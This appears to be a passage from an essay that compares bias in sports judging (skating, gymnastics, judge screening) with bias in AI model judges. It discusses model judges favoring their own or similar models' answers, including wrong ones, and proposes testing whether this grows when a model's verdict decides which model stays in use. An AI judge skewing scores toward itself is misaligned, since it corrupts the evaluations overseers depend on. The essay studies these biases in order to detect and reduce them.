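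Majority voting has the same weakness whenever most evaluators miss a flaw. In the medical test by Recchia and colleagues, a single clinician named the error in 34% of the flawed answers. If nine evaluators each had an independent 34% chance of spotting an error, at least one would spot it 98% of the time, but a majority would spot it only 16% of the time. Real evaluators' errors are correlated, so 98% is too optimistic, but in many cases a few evaluators would still be right and be outvoted.

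*Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested a remedy that lets a minority of checkers reject an output. In the study, 14 models checked whether other models' outputs were valid, and they often accepted invalid ones. With a majority vote, the largest error across six systems that people had also assessed was 14.8%, not much better than the 17.6% of the worst single checker. When four objections were enough to reject an output, the largest error fell to 2.8%. Missing votes caused part of the majority vote's error, and four objections out of 14 is more than a lone dissent. Even so, the result is good evidence that a minority can correctly identify invalid outputs that a majority vote would accept.

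The obvious drawback of a veto is false alarms. If nine evaluators each wrongly object to 5% of sound answers, independently of one another, and one objection is enough to reject an answer, the panel will reject 37% of sound answers. Requiring at least two objections reduces false alarms, but the panel will miss more real flaws.

A better approach is to ask the objector to point out the flaw and then have someone check it, as in Leike's example of the code base. The answer then doesn't depend on how many evaluators noticed the problem. Skating does roughly this for some questions of fact, which it leaves to the technical panel, whose controller can correct a mistaken call.

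This still requires at least one evaluator to notice the flaw. In *STRIVE* (2026), a test of how well models judge plausibility, all 11 model evaluators disagreed with people on the same 5 of 30 items in one category, so no evaluator dissented from the others on those items.

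## Which biases do judges show, and how large are they?

The bias that researchers have measured most often is favoritism toward athletes from a judge's own country. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviews 68 publications, including 34 studies that tested for this bias. Researchers found at least some sign of it in 28 of the 34. Half of the 34 did not account for judges who score everyone generously, but the 12 with the strongest methods all found favoritism in at least one sport.

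In the better studies, judges mark athletes from their own country higher by between 13% and 50% of the standard deviation of different judges' marks for the same performance. A bias of that size is hard to spot in a single mark but clear across thousands.

### How much do skating judges favor compatriots?

The largest dataset is Liu and Shen's, which covers ten seasons of skating up to 2025–26 and contains 206,983 judge-performance pairs. They compared each judge's total with the rest of the panel's totals for the same performance, adjusting for how generous the judge generally was. They expressed the premium as a percentage of a top score for the same kind of program in the same season, so that they could compare different events.

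The median judge's premium for compatriots was 1.65%. A tenth of judges were below 0.13% and a tenth were above 3.30%, though the true spread is narrower because each judge's estimate contains some noise. Sixty judges had premiums too large for chance to explain, even after correcting for the number of judges tested. No judge was significantly harsher on compatriots.

Akabas, a journalist at the sports business site Sportico, gives the equivalent in points for the 2026 Winter Olympics. On average, judges gave skaters from their own country 1.93 points more than the other judges did in the short programs, and 3.34 more in the long ones. Trimming the highest and lowest marks barely reduces a typical bonus, so a skater with one compatriot on a panel of nine gains about a ninth of it. That is roughly 0.6 points over the two programs, which matters only when the result is close.

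The premium for compatriots was about twice as large in ice dance, which has no jumps, as in the men's and women's events. In the singles events, judges favored compatriots more on step sequences than on jumps and spins. Among the three program marks, the premium was largest for composition and smallest for skating skills. This fits the older evidence that vaguer marks allow more bias. Braeunig mentions two earlier studies, one of skating and one of dressage, that found no significant difference of this kind.

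### Is it favoritism or taste?

A judge could give compatriots higher marks without meaning to help them. The judge may like the style of skating taught at home, or may know from national competitions what the skater can do. Liu and Shen therefore looked for patterns that honest preferences would not produce.

Liu and Shen's first test used events, mostly junior ones, where a random draw decides the starting order. The premium was 1.99% for a compatriot who skated first and 1.29% for one who skated last. Their explanation is that a judge marking an early skater doesn't know how many extra points the skater will need, while a judge marking a later one can see whether a few extra points would change the result. If taste and familiarity have the same effect throughout an event, they can account for at most 1.29 percentage points of the average 1.64% premium, which leaves at least a fifth of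 it unexplained.

The assumption about familiarity is questionable, though. A judge who has seen only two skaters that day has little to compare a compatriot with, and may in good faith rely more on memories of how well the compatriot usually skates. That would also make the premium shrink as the event went on.

The evidence on rivals is harder to explain innocently. Liu and Shen counted two skaters as close rivals if they started within three places of each other. In the second program, where the leaders skate last, judges marked their compatriots' close rivals 0.20% lower than the rest of the panel did. When the rival skated after the compatriot, the penalty depended on how the compatriot was doing:

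- If the compatriot was still in contention, the judge marked the rival 0.26% lower.
- If the compatriot was already out of contention, the penalty disappeared (+0.01%).

A judge who disliked the rival's style would have no reason to stop marking the rival down once a compatriot had dropped out of contention. The penalty is only about an eighth of the premium, but several judges can apply it to the same skater. If a skater faces judges from three or four rivals' countries, their penalties add up to 36% to 48% of the premium from one friendly judge.

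Studies in other sports have had mixed results on whether judges mark down their compatriots' rivals. Braeunig found only six studies of the question. Only one gymnastics study both found a penalty and controlled for judges' general generosity, and it put the penalty at just 5–7% of the standard deviation among judges. A surfing study had a result closer to the one in skating. Judges penalized a compatriot's opponent more when the compatriot was at risk of losing than when the compatriot was ahead, but the study didn't control for generosity. Many of the other studies defined rivals as athletes who finished next to each other, which is a problem because the judges' marks help decide the finishing order.

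Weaker evidence suggests that skating judges adjust to one another. In the four seasons up to 2022, the premium judges gave a compatriot in the second program was 0.42% higher when all of the skater's close rivals still to skate had judges from their own countries on the panel than when none did. Liu and Shen found no such effect in the next four seasons. They also tested whether judges favor their colleagues' compatriots, which could be vote trading or courtesy. The estimate fell by half, to 0.14%, and was no longer significant once they accounted for factors such as a skater's past results and choreographer.

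### The 2026 Olympic ice dance

In Milan, Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France beat Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States by 0.46 points in the rhythm dance and 0.97 in the free dance. The French judge's free dance marks put the Americans 7.71 points behind, while five of the other eight judges had them ahead.

The ISU responded that it is "normal for there to be a range of scores" on any panel. To see how far this defence goes, suppose that the French couple really deserved to win the free dance by 0.97 points and that judges' errors are independent. Liu and Shen measured the standard deviation among the judges at 3.62 points. One judge's gap between the two couples would then have a standard deviation of

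$$\sqrt{2} \times 3.62 = 5.1 \text{ points}.$$

An unbiased judge would put the French couple at least 7.71 points ahead about 9% of the time, and at least one judge on a panel of nine would do so about 59% of the time. The real chances are somewhat lower, because part of the 3.62 reflects how generous a judge is overall, which affects both couples' marks. Still, the ISU was right that a gap this large can easily occur on a panel. The gap is more suspicious because it came from the French judge, but two marks from one evening aren't enough to tell whether the judge was biased or just preferred the French couple's skating.

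Liu and Shen instead asked how much the result depended on which judges were drawn for the panels. Thirteen judges were available for the ice dance. A draw picks nine for the rhythm dance. The other four automatically judge the free dance, and a second draw picks five of the first nine to join them. That allows 715 × 126 = 90,090 possible pairs of panels. In the actual draw, the French judge sat on both panels and the American judge only on the second.

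Liu and Shen rescored the event for every combination of judges. Judges who had actually marked a program kept their marks, with a small adjustment for the new panel. For the others, Liu and Shen took the average mark from the judges of neutral countries, then added the estimated biases and some random variation. The table shows how often the French couple came first in each program.

| Which of the two judges the draw picks | French couple first in rhythm dance | French couple first in free dance |
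|---|---|---|
| French judge only | 64.8% | 85.0% |
| Both | 41.8% | 74.5% |
| Neither | 24.1% | 64.2% |
| American judge only | 11.6% | 48.7% |

The French judge's presence on the panel was worth about 0.9 points to the French couple in the rhythm dance, more than the 0.46 points they won it by. That figure may partly reflect the judge's honest opinion of the performances, so it doesn't show how biased the judge was.

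Over the whole event, another couple won gold in 45–57% of the redraws, compared with 32–34% in the simulation with honest disagreement alone. The 57% comes from a version without random variation, so it is fairer to compare 45% with 32–34%, a difference of roughly 12 percentage points. Even this comparison is rough, because the simulation of honest disagreement treated the official scores as correct, which favored the French couple, while the redraws relied partly on neutral judges who had liked that couple's rhythm dance less.

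Still, bias probably made the result depend more on the draw. No redraw changed the winner in the men's and pairs events, where the champions won by more than ten points.

### Some gymnastics judges show no national bias

*National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018) analyzed marks from 21 competitions. Judges disagree less about excellent routines, so the paper compared the premium judges gave gymnasts from their own country with the typical judging error for routines of the same quality.

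Judges in trampoline and acrobatic gymnastics showed no national bias. The estimate for acrobatics was 4% of a typical error, with a standard error of 6 percentage points, so a bias as large as the 43% in men's artistic gymnastics is very unlikely. That 43% was the highest of any discipline, and it rose to about two-thirds among the top finalists. In aerobic gymnastics the bias was 25%, and it doubled in finals. The researchers don't explain why some disciplines showed no bias.

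For a men's routine worth 9.0, the typical judging error is 0.15 points, so a premium of 43% of that error adds only about 0.06 points. Heiniger and Mercier found only one artistic gymnastics final, in 2013, in which national bias changed who was on the podium. A few judges were much more biased than average, with premiums two or three times the typical error.

Fung, Han and Mickevics (2025) disagree with them about men's gymnastics in *Using structural equation modelling to reassess bias in judging the vault event*. They studied 133 vault scores from seven execution judges in men's qualification at the 2022 World Championships. The judges' nationality did not significantly predict the scores, and Fung and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of bias. The difficulty of the vault mattered most for the ranking.

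One event provides a small sample of marks for compatriots. Seven judges marking 133 vaults produce 931 marks. In Heiniger and Mercier's data, only 1.9% of marks in men's gymnastics were for compatriots, which would mean about 18 such marks in the vault event. The average of 18 marks has a standard error of about 24% of one judge's typical error, so a real premium of 43% would fail to reach significance slightly more than half the time. Gymnastics judges may have improved since 2016, and a qualifying round may bring out less bias than a final, but we can't tell from the vault result whether either is true.

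### Do famous skaters get higher marks?

Findlay and Ste-Marie (2004), in *A Reputation Bias in Figure Skating Judging*, had 12 judges mark the short programs of 14 female skaters. Some of the skaters were familiar to half the judges and unknown to the others. Judges who knew a skater ranked her higher and gave her higher technical marks, but their artistic marks were no different. The two groups of judges also didn't differ significantly in the elements they identified or the deductions they made. This suggests that the judges saw much the same skating but valued it differently when they knew the skater. With 12 judges, the experiment gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size, and skating has since replaced its scoring system.

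More recently, Courty's *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?* found that skating judges rely on results from the first program when they mark the second, despite explicit instructions to ignore them. The starting order gives them a strong hint of those results, since better skaters from the first round start later. Courty compared skaters on either side of the cutoffs in this system, who should be about equally good. The judges' reliance on earlier results made the final rankings less accurate, and the problem was worse when the starting order gave only a coarse signal of how a skater had done.

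### Is it better to go last?

Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, found that competitors who appeared later tended to get higher marks. A second analysis by Bruine de Bruin, with a larger set of skating results, found the same thing. A random draw set the first-round order, so better skaters couldn't have arranged to go later. Skaters who drew a late start did better in both rounds. A higher first-round score earned them a late start in the second round, so the first draw could raise both scores.

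A random draw gives every competitor the same chance of a late slot, but it doesn't prove that judges are the reason later competitors score higher. People may perform better when they follow others, as Bruine de Bruin points out in Discover's *And the Last Shall Be First*. An experiment with short stories avoids this problem, because a story is the same whenever it is read. People who rated stories in random order over two weeks gave higher ratings as they went along. In gymnastics, however, Rotthoff (2020) found no consistent advantage in going later.

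The previous competitor's performance may also affect a score. Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, found that gymnasts at the 2004 Olympics got higher marks after a good routine than after a poor one. They argued that judges who focus on what two athletes have in common pull the second mark toward the first, while judges who focus on the differences push it away. But the starting order wasn't random, so the result may reflect gymnasts of similar ability following one another, and Rotthoff later looked for the effect and didn't find it. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* reports the opposite pattern at the 2012 and 2016 Games, where following a high-scoring dive was a disadvantage. The theory allows for both results, so it gives officials little help in correcting for the effect.

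### What happens when judges see each other's marks?

In some sports, judges learn their colleagues' marks after each performance. *The impact of open feedback on conformity among judges in rope skipping* (Boen, Vanden Auweele and colleagues, 2006) tested whether this makes them conform. The researchers put 27 certified judges into panels of up to five and showed every panel the same 30 performances on video. During the first 15 performances, judges on some panels saw each other's marks and judges on the other panels didn't. The researchers varied this again for the last 15.

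Judges who saw their colleagues' marks agreed more closely. The extra agreement disappeared when the feedback stopped, which suggests that the judges had wanted to avoid standing out. In a similar experiment with 23 Flemish gymnastics judges, however, the marks stayed close together after the feedback stopped, as if the judges had used their colleagues' marks to learn what the right score was.

Conformity can have a fairly large effect. According to *Judges in judo conform to the referee because of the reactive feedback* (2013), judges departed from the referee's score at least 10% less often when they knew the score. None of these results shows whether the marks became more accurate. Conformity improves a panel's marks if the judges whom the others follow are right, but spreads their mistakes if they are wrong.

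### Do models favor their own work?

The closest thing to national bias in AI evaluation is self-preference, in which a model judge scores its own outputs higher than they deserve. The 2025 paper *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that model judges also gave higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own.

Researchers face the same difficulty here as with skating, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) addressed this with questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming that have checkable answers. Much of the apparent favoritism was justified. But models also tended to prefer their own answers when those were wrong. Stronger models were wrong less often, though they showed this bias more when they were wrong. Models showed less of it when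 they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Skating researchers have no answer key, so they can't separate justified preference from bias this way.

Self-preference is only loosely comparable to national bias because it doesn't have to be strategic. A skating judge knows which skaters are compatriots and may want them to win. A model judge often has no information about who wrote an answer, and it may give higher scores to familiar wording or reasoning, more like a French judge who honestly likes French skating. Developers could test for strategy much as Liu and Shen did, by changing what is at stake. They could have a model grade the same answers several times, telling it in only some cases that its verdict will decide which model stays in use. If self-preference grew with the stakes, taste alone would be a less plausible explanation.

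Self-preference can also do more damage than an equally large bias toward compatriots. A skating judge contributes a ninth of the score, and most skaters compete for other countries. When a developer trains a model using a single related model as the judge, the full bias affects every score.

### Position, length and confidence

The order in which a model judge reads two answers can change its verdict. This resembles the advantage of skating late, except that the model judge has both answers available at once and may favor the first. In *A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 15 model judges on more than 150,000 comparisons. The bias varied a lot between judges and tasks, and it depended strongly on the difference in quality between the two answers. As in skating, a small bias is most likely to change the result when the contest is close.

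Position bias is probably the easiest of these to deal with. A developer can repeat a comparison with the answers swapped and count it as a tie if the verdict changes. This check wouldn't work in Olympic skating because the finalists couldn't be expected to perform the same way if they skated again in reverse order.

A preference for long answers is most like difficulty bias in gymnastics, where an ambitious routine seems to earn better execution marks. The lawyers in the 2026 experiment by Yang and colleagues may have had this preference, since much of their success at picking the better answer was associated with length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues asked one model to answer the same questions briefly and in detail, and a model judge compared each version with the model's normal answers. The brief answers won 22.9% of their comparisons, and the detailed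 answers won 64.3%. Longer answers may contain more useful information, but a swing this large from a change of instructions suggests that a developer could easily mistake extra words for a better model.

Confident wording, like a famous name, can make an evaluator expect good work. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2025) found that all the model judges it tested, including GPT-4o, tended to mark answers down for phrases about how sure the writer was, especially phrases that expressed doubt. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that human raters noticed fewer factual errors in answers with an assertive tone. In Findlay and Ste-Marie's experiment, by contrast, judges recorded similar deductions whether or not they knew the skater. A confident tone may therefore be a more serious problem than a famous name, because it can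 stop the evaluator from seeing mistakes.

A reputation is also harder to fake than a confident tone. A skater usually earns one by skating well, so it is some evidence of ability. Any model can learn to sound certain, and once training has rewarded certainty, a confident tone is even weaker evidence that an answer is right.

Conformity has the least direct counterpart in AI evaluation. Human raters normally work separately, and a developer can easily keep model judges from seeing each other's verdicts. That would help if the models agreed because they copied each other, as the rope-skipping judges did. But the nine models in Kohli's jury made many of the same mistakes without seeing each other's answers, so judging separately did not make them independent.

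## How are inaccurate or biased judges found and corrected?

Judges who mark separately can still be careless or partial, and a sport that wants to retrain or replace such judges has to identify them. This is hard when nobody has a list of correct scores. The FIG began developing the Judge Evaluation Program for this purpose in 2006. Mercier and Heiniger later rebuilt the statistics behind it, using the same marks as in their study of national bias, and *Judging the judges* explains how it works.

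### How gymnastics scores its judges

The program starts with a reference score for each routine, which stands in for the score the rules call for. During a competition, this is usually the median of the panel's marks, because officials need quick feedback. Afterwards, two to seven members of a technical committee review the video and set a more careful score.

Comparing judges by their raw errors would be unfair, because some routines are much harder to mark than others. In an Olympics website interview also called *Judging the judges*, Mercier said that an error of 0.3 or 0.4 is completely normal on a pommel horse routine worth 7.5, but that giving a vault 9.5 instead of 9.1 would be "an outrageous difference".

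How much judges disagree depends on the quality of the routine as well as the apparatus, since they have less to disagree about when there are few faults. If a judge has some chance of missing or misjudging each fault, independently of the others, the variance of the judge's total error (the square of its standard deviation) grows in proportion to the number of faults. Mercier and Heiniger found roughly this pattern in real marks. The variance fell almost linearly as the reference score rose, although it didn't reach zero for the best routines.

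They therefore fitted a curve for each apparatus, which gives the typical error at a reference score of $c$:

$$\hat\sigma(c) = \max(\alpha + \beta e^{\gamma c},\ 0.05).$$

The values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from past marks. The minimum of 0.05 stops the program from demanding impossible accuracy on a nearly perfect routine. If a judge gives a mark of $s$, the marking score for that routine is the judge's error divided by the typical error, and the overall marking score $M$ combines all $n$ routines:

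$$m = \frac{s - c}{\hat\sigma(c)}, \qquad M = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum m^2}.$$

A perfect judge would have an $M$ of 0, and a judge whose errors always equaled the typical error would have an $M$ of 1. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones.

The numbers in the following example of four routines are invented, except for 0.15, which is Heiniger and Mercier's figure for the typical error on a men's routine worth 9.0.

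| Reference score | Judge's mark | Error | Typical error | Marking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 9.3 | +0.3 | 0.15 | +2.0 |
| 8.5 | 8.4 | −0.1 | 0.20 | −0.5 |
| 8.0 | 8.2 | +0.2 | 0.25 | +0.8 |
| 7.5 | 7.2 | −0.3 | 0.30 | −1.0 |

The overall score is

$$M = \sqrt{\frac{4 + 0.25 + 0.64 + 1}{4}} = 1.21,$$

so this judge is somewhat less accurate than average. The judge was off by 0.3 on both the best and the worst routine, but the error on the best one counts four times as much after squaring. Without that routine, $M$ would be 0.79, which is better than average. One mark can reverse the verdict on a judge who has marked only a few routines, so the program needs to follow judges over a long period.

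The program also flags an individual mark as suspicious when its error is larger than both 0.1 and $2\hat\sigma(c)M$, which is twice the judge's usual error on such a routine. For the judge in the table, the limit on the 9.0 routine is 2 × 0.15 × 1.21 = 0.36, so the 9.3 is not flagged. A more accurate judge with an $M$ of 0.6 would have a limit of 0.18, and the program would flag the same mark. An erratic judge therefore has more room than an accurate one to favor a compatriot, but should already be in trouble for a poor marking score.

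About 5% of marks get a flag. A flag doesn't prove cheating, because the judge may have made an honest mistake.

The FIG used to rate judges on whether they ranked the gymnasts in the right order, as well as on the accuracy of their marks. To test this ranking score, Mercier and Heiniger simulated 1,000 equally good judges marking the men's floor final from the 2016 Olympics. Depending on the weight given to each place, the score either mostly duplicated the marking score or penalized good judges who happened to make a small error in separating two medallists. The FIG stopped using the ranking score.

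### What happens to the results?

According to Mercier, judges aren't paid, and the most prestigious thing the FIG can offer them is a place at the Olympics. The FIG uses the marking scores to help decide which judges go. These scores can also show more about a judge than a license exam does. The men's execution exam for 2017–2020 had 30 routines, while the program can follow a judge through thousands of marks in real competitions. Most of the judges in the data already held the top license, but they still differed significantly in accuracy.

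FIG's *General Judges' Rules* (2026) still require an exam result of "excellent" in difficulty and "very good" in execution for the top category. Judges in the Olympic disciplines also need experience at four or more international competitions.

FIG's *Appendix to the Codes of Points* (2026) requires the technical committee to review the judges' scores on video after a competition, and the results can lead to a warning or a disciplinary complaint. The official in charge of the judging also proposes rewards for the best judges and sanctions for those who fell short.

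Marking scores can also show where training is weak. In artistic gymnastics, where men almost always judge men and women judge women, the female judges were about 15% more accurate. Their task may be easier, because women's routines have eight elements instead of ten and female judges learn four apparatus instead of six. But there was also a smaller gap in trampoline, where male and female judges have the same training and judge the same routines. Mercier and Heiniger advised the FIG to review how it selects and trains male judges.

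Judges can also get the results in time to use them. *An Efficient Method to Evaluate and Enhance Sport Judges' Performance During Competition* (León-Prados and Ramos) describes a spreadsheet that produced a confidential report for each judge every day at four acrobatic gymnastics events. Three experts set the reference scores, and they had to mark a routine again from video if they disagreed by more than the allowed amount (0.1 for the best routines and 0.6 for much weaker ones). The researchers sent 1,240 reports to 76 judges and suggest that the judges' performance stayed high or improved. This is weak evidence that the reports helped, because the researchers compared earlier and later sessions of the same events, and judges may improve with practice anyway.

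### Does it help to hide who gave which mark?

Measuring accuracy doesn't remove a judge's reasons to cheat. After the pairs figure skating event at the 2002 Winter Olympics, the French judge said that her federation had pressed her to favor the Russian pair in exchange for a Russian vote for the French ice dancers. She later took this back. The International Skating Union responded partly by hiding which judge gave which mark.

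Keeping judges' marks anonymous may discourage vote trading, because either judge can secretly break the deal, whereas public marks would let each check that the other kept it. But anonymity also keeps journalists, fans and rival federations from noticing a biased judge.

Zitzewitz tested which effect was stronger. Because marks were anonymous, nobody outside the ISU could compare a judge with the rest of the panel, so he compared each skater's scores with and without a compatriot on the panel. The difference includes both the compatriot's favoritism and any help from the other judges.

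There is no sign that anonymous marking made skating results fairer. A skater's advantage from having a compatriot on the panel rose by about 20% after the marks became anonymous, though the increase wasn't statistically significant and may be chance. The average panel had also grown from 8.4 judges to 11.1, which should have diluted each judge's influence, yet the advantage didn't shrink. It rose slightly again when skating introduced its new points system. The method measures vote trading and ordinary favoritism only in combination, so vote trading may have fallen while favoritism rose.

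The International Skating Union ended anonymous judging after the 2015–16 season. Most recent evidence on bias in skating, including Liu and Shen's, depends on that decision.

### Who should choose the judges?

The international federation chooses ski jumping judges for events like the Olympics, but national federations choose the skating judges. Zitzewitz found that ski jumping's federation picked the judges with the least national bias, while the skating federations picked those with the most.

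The way judges are selected affects how they behave beforehand. Ski jumping judges were less biased at minor competitions than at major ones, perhaps because they didn't want to lose their chance of an Olympic place, whereas skating judges were more biased at minor competitions. When an athlete had a compatriot on the panel, the other ski jumping judges marked that athlete slightly lower, which canceled out the compatriot's higher marks. In skating, the other judges marked the athlete higher too.

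These findings predate skating's reforms, and the two sports differ in other ways. For example, ski jumping results also depend on the measured length of the jump, so judges have less influence on them. But the explanation makes sense, because a national federation wants its athletes to win and has little reason to send a strict judge.

Skating's major championships now draw panels at random, but this only partly solves the problem. The ISU draws the federations, and each one then names its own judge. A draw can disrupt a deal that judges made beforehand. When nine of thirteen judges are drawn for the first panel, two particular judges will both be on it in 46% of draws, and a group of five will all be on it in only about 10%. A draw doesn't stop a judge acting alone from favoring compatriots, and it can make a close result depend on luck, as it did in the 2026 ice dance.

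### Did screening and sanctions reduce bias in skating?

Liu and Shen found that the compatriot premium in skating fell by 44% on judges' total scores between 2016–17 and 2025–26. It fell by about half on the grades for individual elements and by 51% on the program marks. Most of the decline came in two steps.

| Seasons | Average premium on total scores |
|---|---|
| 2016–17 to 2017–18 | 2.43% |
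| 2018–19 to 2019–20 | 1.92% |
| 2021–22 to 2025–26 | 1.44% |

The first drop came after the ISU suspended two judges for national bias at the 2018 Winter Olympics. The ISU also began requiring the commission that reviews judges' marks to report suspected national bias at every competition. The second drop came as the ISU made these reviews more detailed, requiring the commission to compare a judge's total for a skater with the same judge's totals for the two skaters placed just above and the two just below. Around the same time, the ISU suspended another judge for a year.

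These dates don't prove that enforcement caused the decline, because skating also widened the scale for grading elements in 2018, from ±3 to ±5. One extra grade was a sixth of the old range and is a tenth of the new one, so a judge who kept adding one grade for a compatriot would look 40% less biased on Liu and Shen's measure for elements. The decline they found in that measure was smaller than 40%.

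The program marks are better evidence, because their scale didn't change that year and the premium on them still fell by about a quarter. The second drop didn't coincide with a change of scale either, but it followed the pandemic season, which may have changed which judges were working. Judges probably became more careful because somebody was checking, but we can't tell from the data how much of the decline this explains.

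Screening can also be unfair to individual judges. Liu and Shen decided not to name biased judges because a statistical test is more likely to flag those who sit on many panels and come from large federations. Two judges with the same bias could get different results because one had marked more compatriots. It therefore makes sense for a person to review each case. Of seven ISU investigations in Liu and Shen's analysis, three ended in suspensions and one in a warning, and the ISU dismissed the other three.

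A judge can also evade a screen that checks only for generous marks to compatriots by marking down the compatriots' rivals instead. Liu and Shen want the ISU to check for that too.

Liu and Shen also propose excluding judges from the leading skaters' federations when possible. The ISU already excludes officials from the Olympic technical panel if their compatriots are expected to finish in the top five. When Liu and Shen removed the French and American judges from their simulated redraws of the 2026 ice dance, the French couple led the rhythm dance in 26% of redraws instead of 39%, and the free dance in 62% instead of 70%.

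This would remove an obvious conflict of interest without requiring proof that a judge was biased. But some strong skating countries probably also have some of the most experienced judges. If excluding them isn't practical, Liu and Shen suggest including judges from all the contenders' federations or from none.

### What if the whole panel is wrong?

Screening and marking scores reveal judges who differ from a reference. When that reference comes from the panel itself, these methods can't reveal a mistake that most of the panel makes.

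Suppose seven judges should each take off 0.3 for a bent leg, but six of them miss it. The median is then 0.3 too high, so the six appear accurate and the seventh appears too harsh. If this happens often, the seventh judge gets a poor marking score and may not be selected for the Olympics. A program that rewards agreement could therefore gradually remove the judges who notice the most errors.

Mercier and Heiniger point out that if every judge on an apparatus were terrible, half of them would still perform better than the median judge. The FIG told them that no apparatus had only outstanding judges, so the program's qualitative grades rest on the assumption that most judges are good.

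The FIG had tried to guard against bad panels by adding two hand-picked reference judges, whose marks could override part of the panel's score. Mercier and Heiniger found that these judges were no more accurate than the others and recommended that the FIG stop giving them extra power. The published version of *Judging the judges* (2021) reports that the work has led to rule changes. But the test measured accuracy against the median mark. Five of the usual seven marks behind that median came from ordinary panel judges, so a reference judge who noticed something the panel had missed would have looked inaccurate.

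Video provides a more independent check. In a rhythmic gymnastics example from the FIG appendix, a supervisor also marks the routine and must enter a score before seeing anyone else's. Four judges deduct 2.0, 2.1, 2.1 and 3.0 points for execution, and the supervisor deducts 2.9. The gap is large enough to trigger a video review. If the review supports the supervisor, all four deductions become 2.9. Measured against the median, the fourth judge would have had the largest error, even though that judge was nearly right and the other three were wrong.

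Reviewers can make mistakes too, and slow motion can't settle whether a routine was artistic. But it gives them better evidence of physical faults than the judges had. To find errors that they all make, AI evaluators also need better evidence than they had when they first judged.

### Estimating which raters to trust

Some of sport's remedies are easy to copy. A developer can stop a model from grading its own answers or those of closely related models, much as Liu and Shen would exclude the leading skaters' federations. That should reduce self-preference but do little about the errors that strong models from different companies share. A developer that picks the evaluators for its own model also has a conflict of interest, like a national skating federation.

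Researchers have long had ways to estimate how reliable raters are without an answer key. The best known is from Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979 for medical records, where clinicians may disagree and the truth is unavailable. Applied to raters who check whether AI answers are sound, it works like this:

1. Treat the majority verdict on each answer as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate how often each rater passes a flawed answer and how often each rejects a sound one.
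3. Recalculate the probability that each answer is sound, giving more weight to the more reliable raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Suppose that half of all answers are sound, and that the method has estimated one rater to be right 95% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The good rater passes an answer and the other two reject it. The odds that the answer is sound are

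$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{0.40}{0.60} \times \frac{0.40}{0.60} = 8.4,$$

or a probability of about 89%. A majority vote would have rejected it.

This basic version assumes that raters' errors are independent once the truth about an answer is fixed. As with the bent leg, if most raters make the same mistake, it will treat their agreement as evidence that they are reliable and give less weight to anyone who disagrees. Weighting the votes did little to improve Kohli's jury of nine models, whose errors were strongly correlated.

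Another method, the many-facet Rasch model, separates the quality of the work from the severity of the person marking it. In its simplest form, with only pass or fail,

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{pass})}{P(\text{fail})} = \text{quality} - \text{difficulty of the criterion} - \text{severity of the rater}.$$

If an answer's quality minus difficulty is 1, a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 passes it 82% of the time, and a strict rater with a severity of 1 passes it 50% of the time. The model estimates quality, difficulty and severity together from many ratings. This requires some overlap between raters. If two raters never mark the same work and nothing else links them, nobody can tell whether one was stricter or just got worse answers.

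Correcting for raters' strictness is useful when each rater scores different answers. It matters less when raters compare pairs of answers, because a rater's strictness cancels out. It may not help much with expert graders either, since the physicians who graded HealthBench answers differed very little in strictness.

### Test questions with known answers

A more direct approach is to mix questions with known answers into a rater's normal work. Companies that hire large numbers of online raters commonly do this to catch people who are careless or clicking at random. It can also reveal errors that all the raters share, as long as the known answers come from a source other than those raters.

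Inaccurate or biased judges often aren't found or corrected. When OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, it gave candidates a screening test and preferred those who agreed more with its researchers. This makes sense if the goal is to apply the researchers' standards consistently, but such a test can't reveal the researchers' mistakes.

A small number of trusted answers can greatly reduce error. *Beyond Consensus* tested a minority veto for model checkers and also estimated the checkers' biases directly from a small set of human-labeled outputs. The largest error was 2.8% with the veto and 1.2% with the bias estimates.

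Measuring one rater's accuracy takes longer. To reliably tell a rater who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 85% of the time, a developer needs about 400 test questions per rater. If a tenth of the questions a person rates are test questions, that person has to complete about 4,000 ratings. A model judge can answer 400 questions in minutes, although it may have seen some of them during training.

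### Where do known answers come from when the task is too hard for people?

For some tasks, a developer can get better answers by using more time or more experts, as the FIG does with video review and *FindTheFlaws* did by using several clinicians for its medical questions. This lets the developer test more, but only on questions that a group of good experts with plenty of time could answer.

Researchers can also test evaluators on questions that are too hard for them but not for experts. For example, they can ask people with no medical training to judge medical answers with a model's help, and compare their verdicts with those of doctors. If a method of assistance works well in these tests, it may also help doctors judge answers that are too hard for them to judge alone, but researchers can't check this in the same way because they have no better experts to compare the doctors with.

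Developers can use mathematics to test evaluators even when nobody involved could have written the proof being judged. They can take a long proof that a computer has checked, change one step so that the checker rejects it, and ask evaluators to find the error. The same method works for programs with a formal proof of correctness. However, a deliberately inserted error may be easier to find than one a model makes by itself.

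Forecasts and some scientific predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. A developer can save evaluators' verdicts and score them then, but the model may have been replaced several times by that point.

All of these sources favor work that can be checked. An evaluator who does well on proofs and forecasts may still be poor at judging a legal strategy or a company's plan, and test questions are hardest to write for those tasks. Evaluators may also behave differently if they can tell which questions are tests. A developer can make tests harder to recognize by using questions that look like ordinary work, but for output beyond human ability there may be few realistic examples with known answers.

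## What happens when performers train for the score?

A judge can apply a rubric accurately and still reward the wrong thing, because performers study the rubric too. Coaches plan programs around the scoring tables. Rule-makers usually want this, and they give a hard jump a high value so that skaters will learn it. But performers also find ways to earn more points than the rule-makers intended.

### The second-half bonus in figure skating

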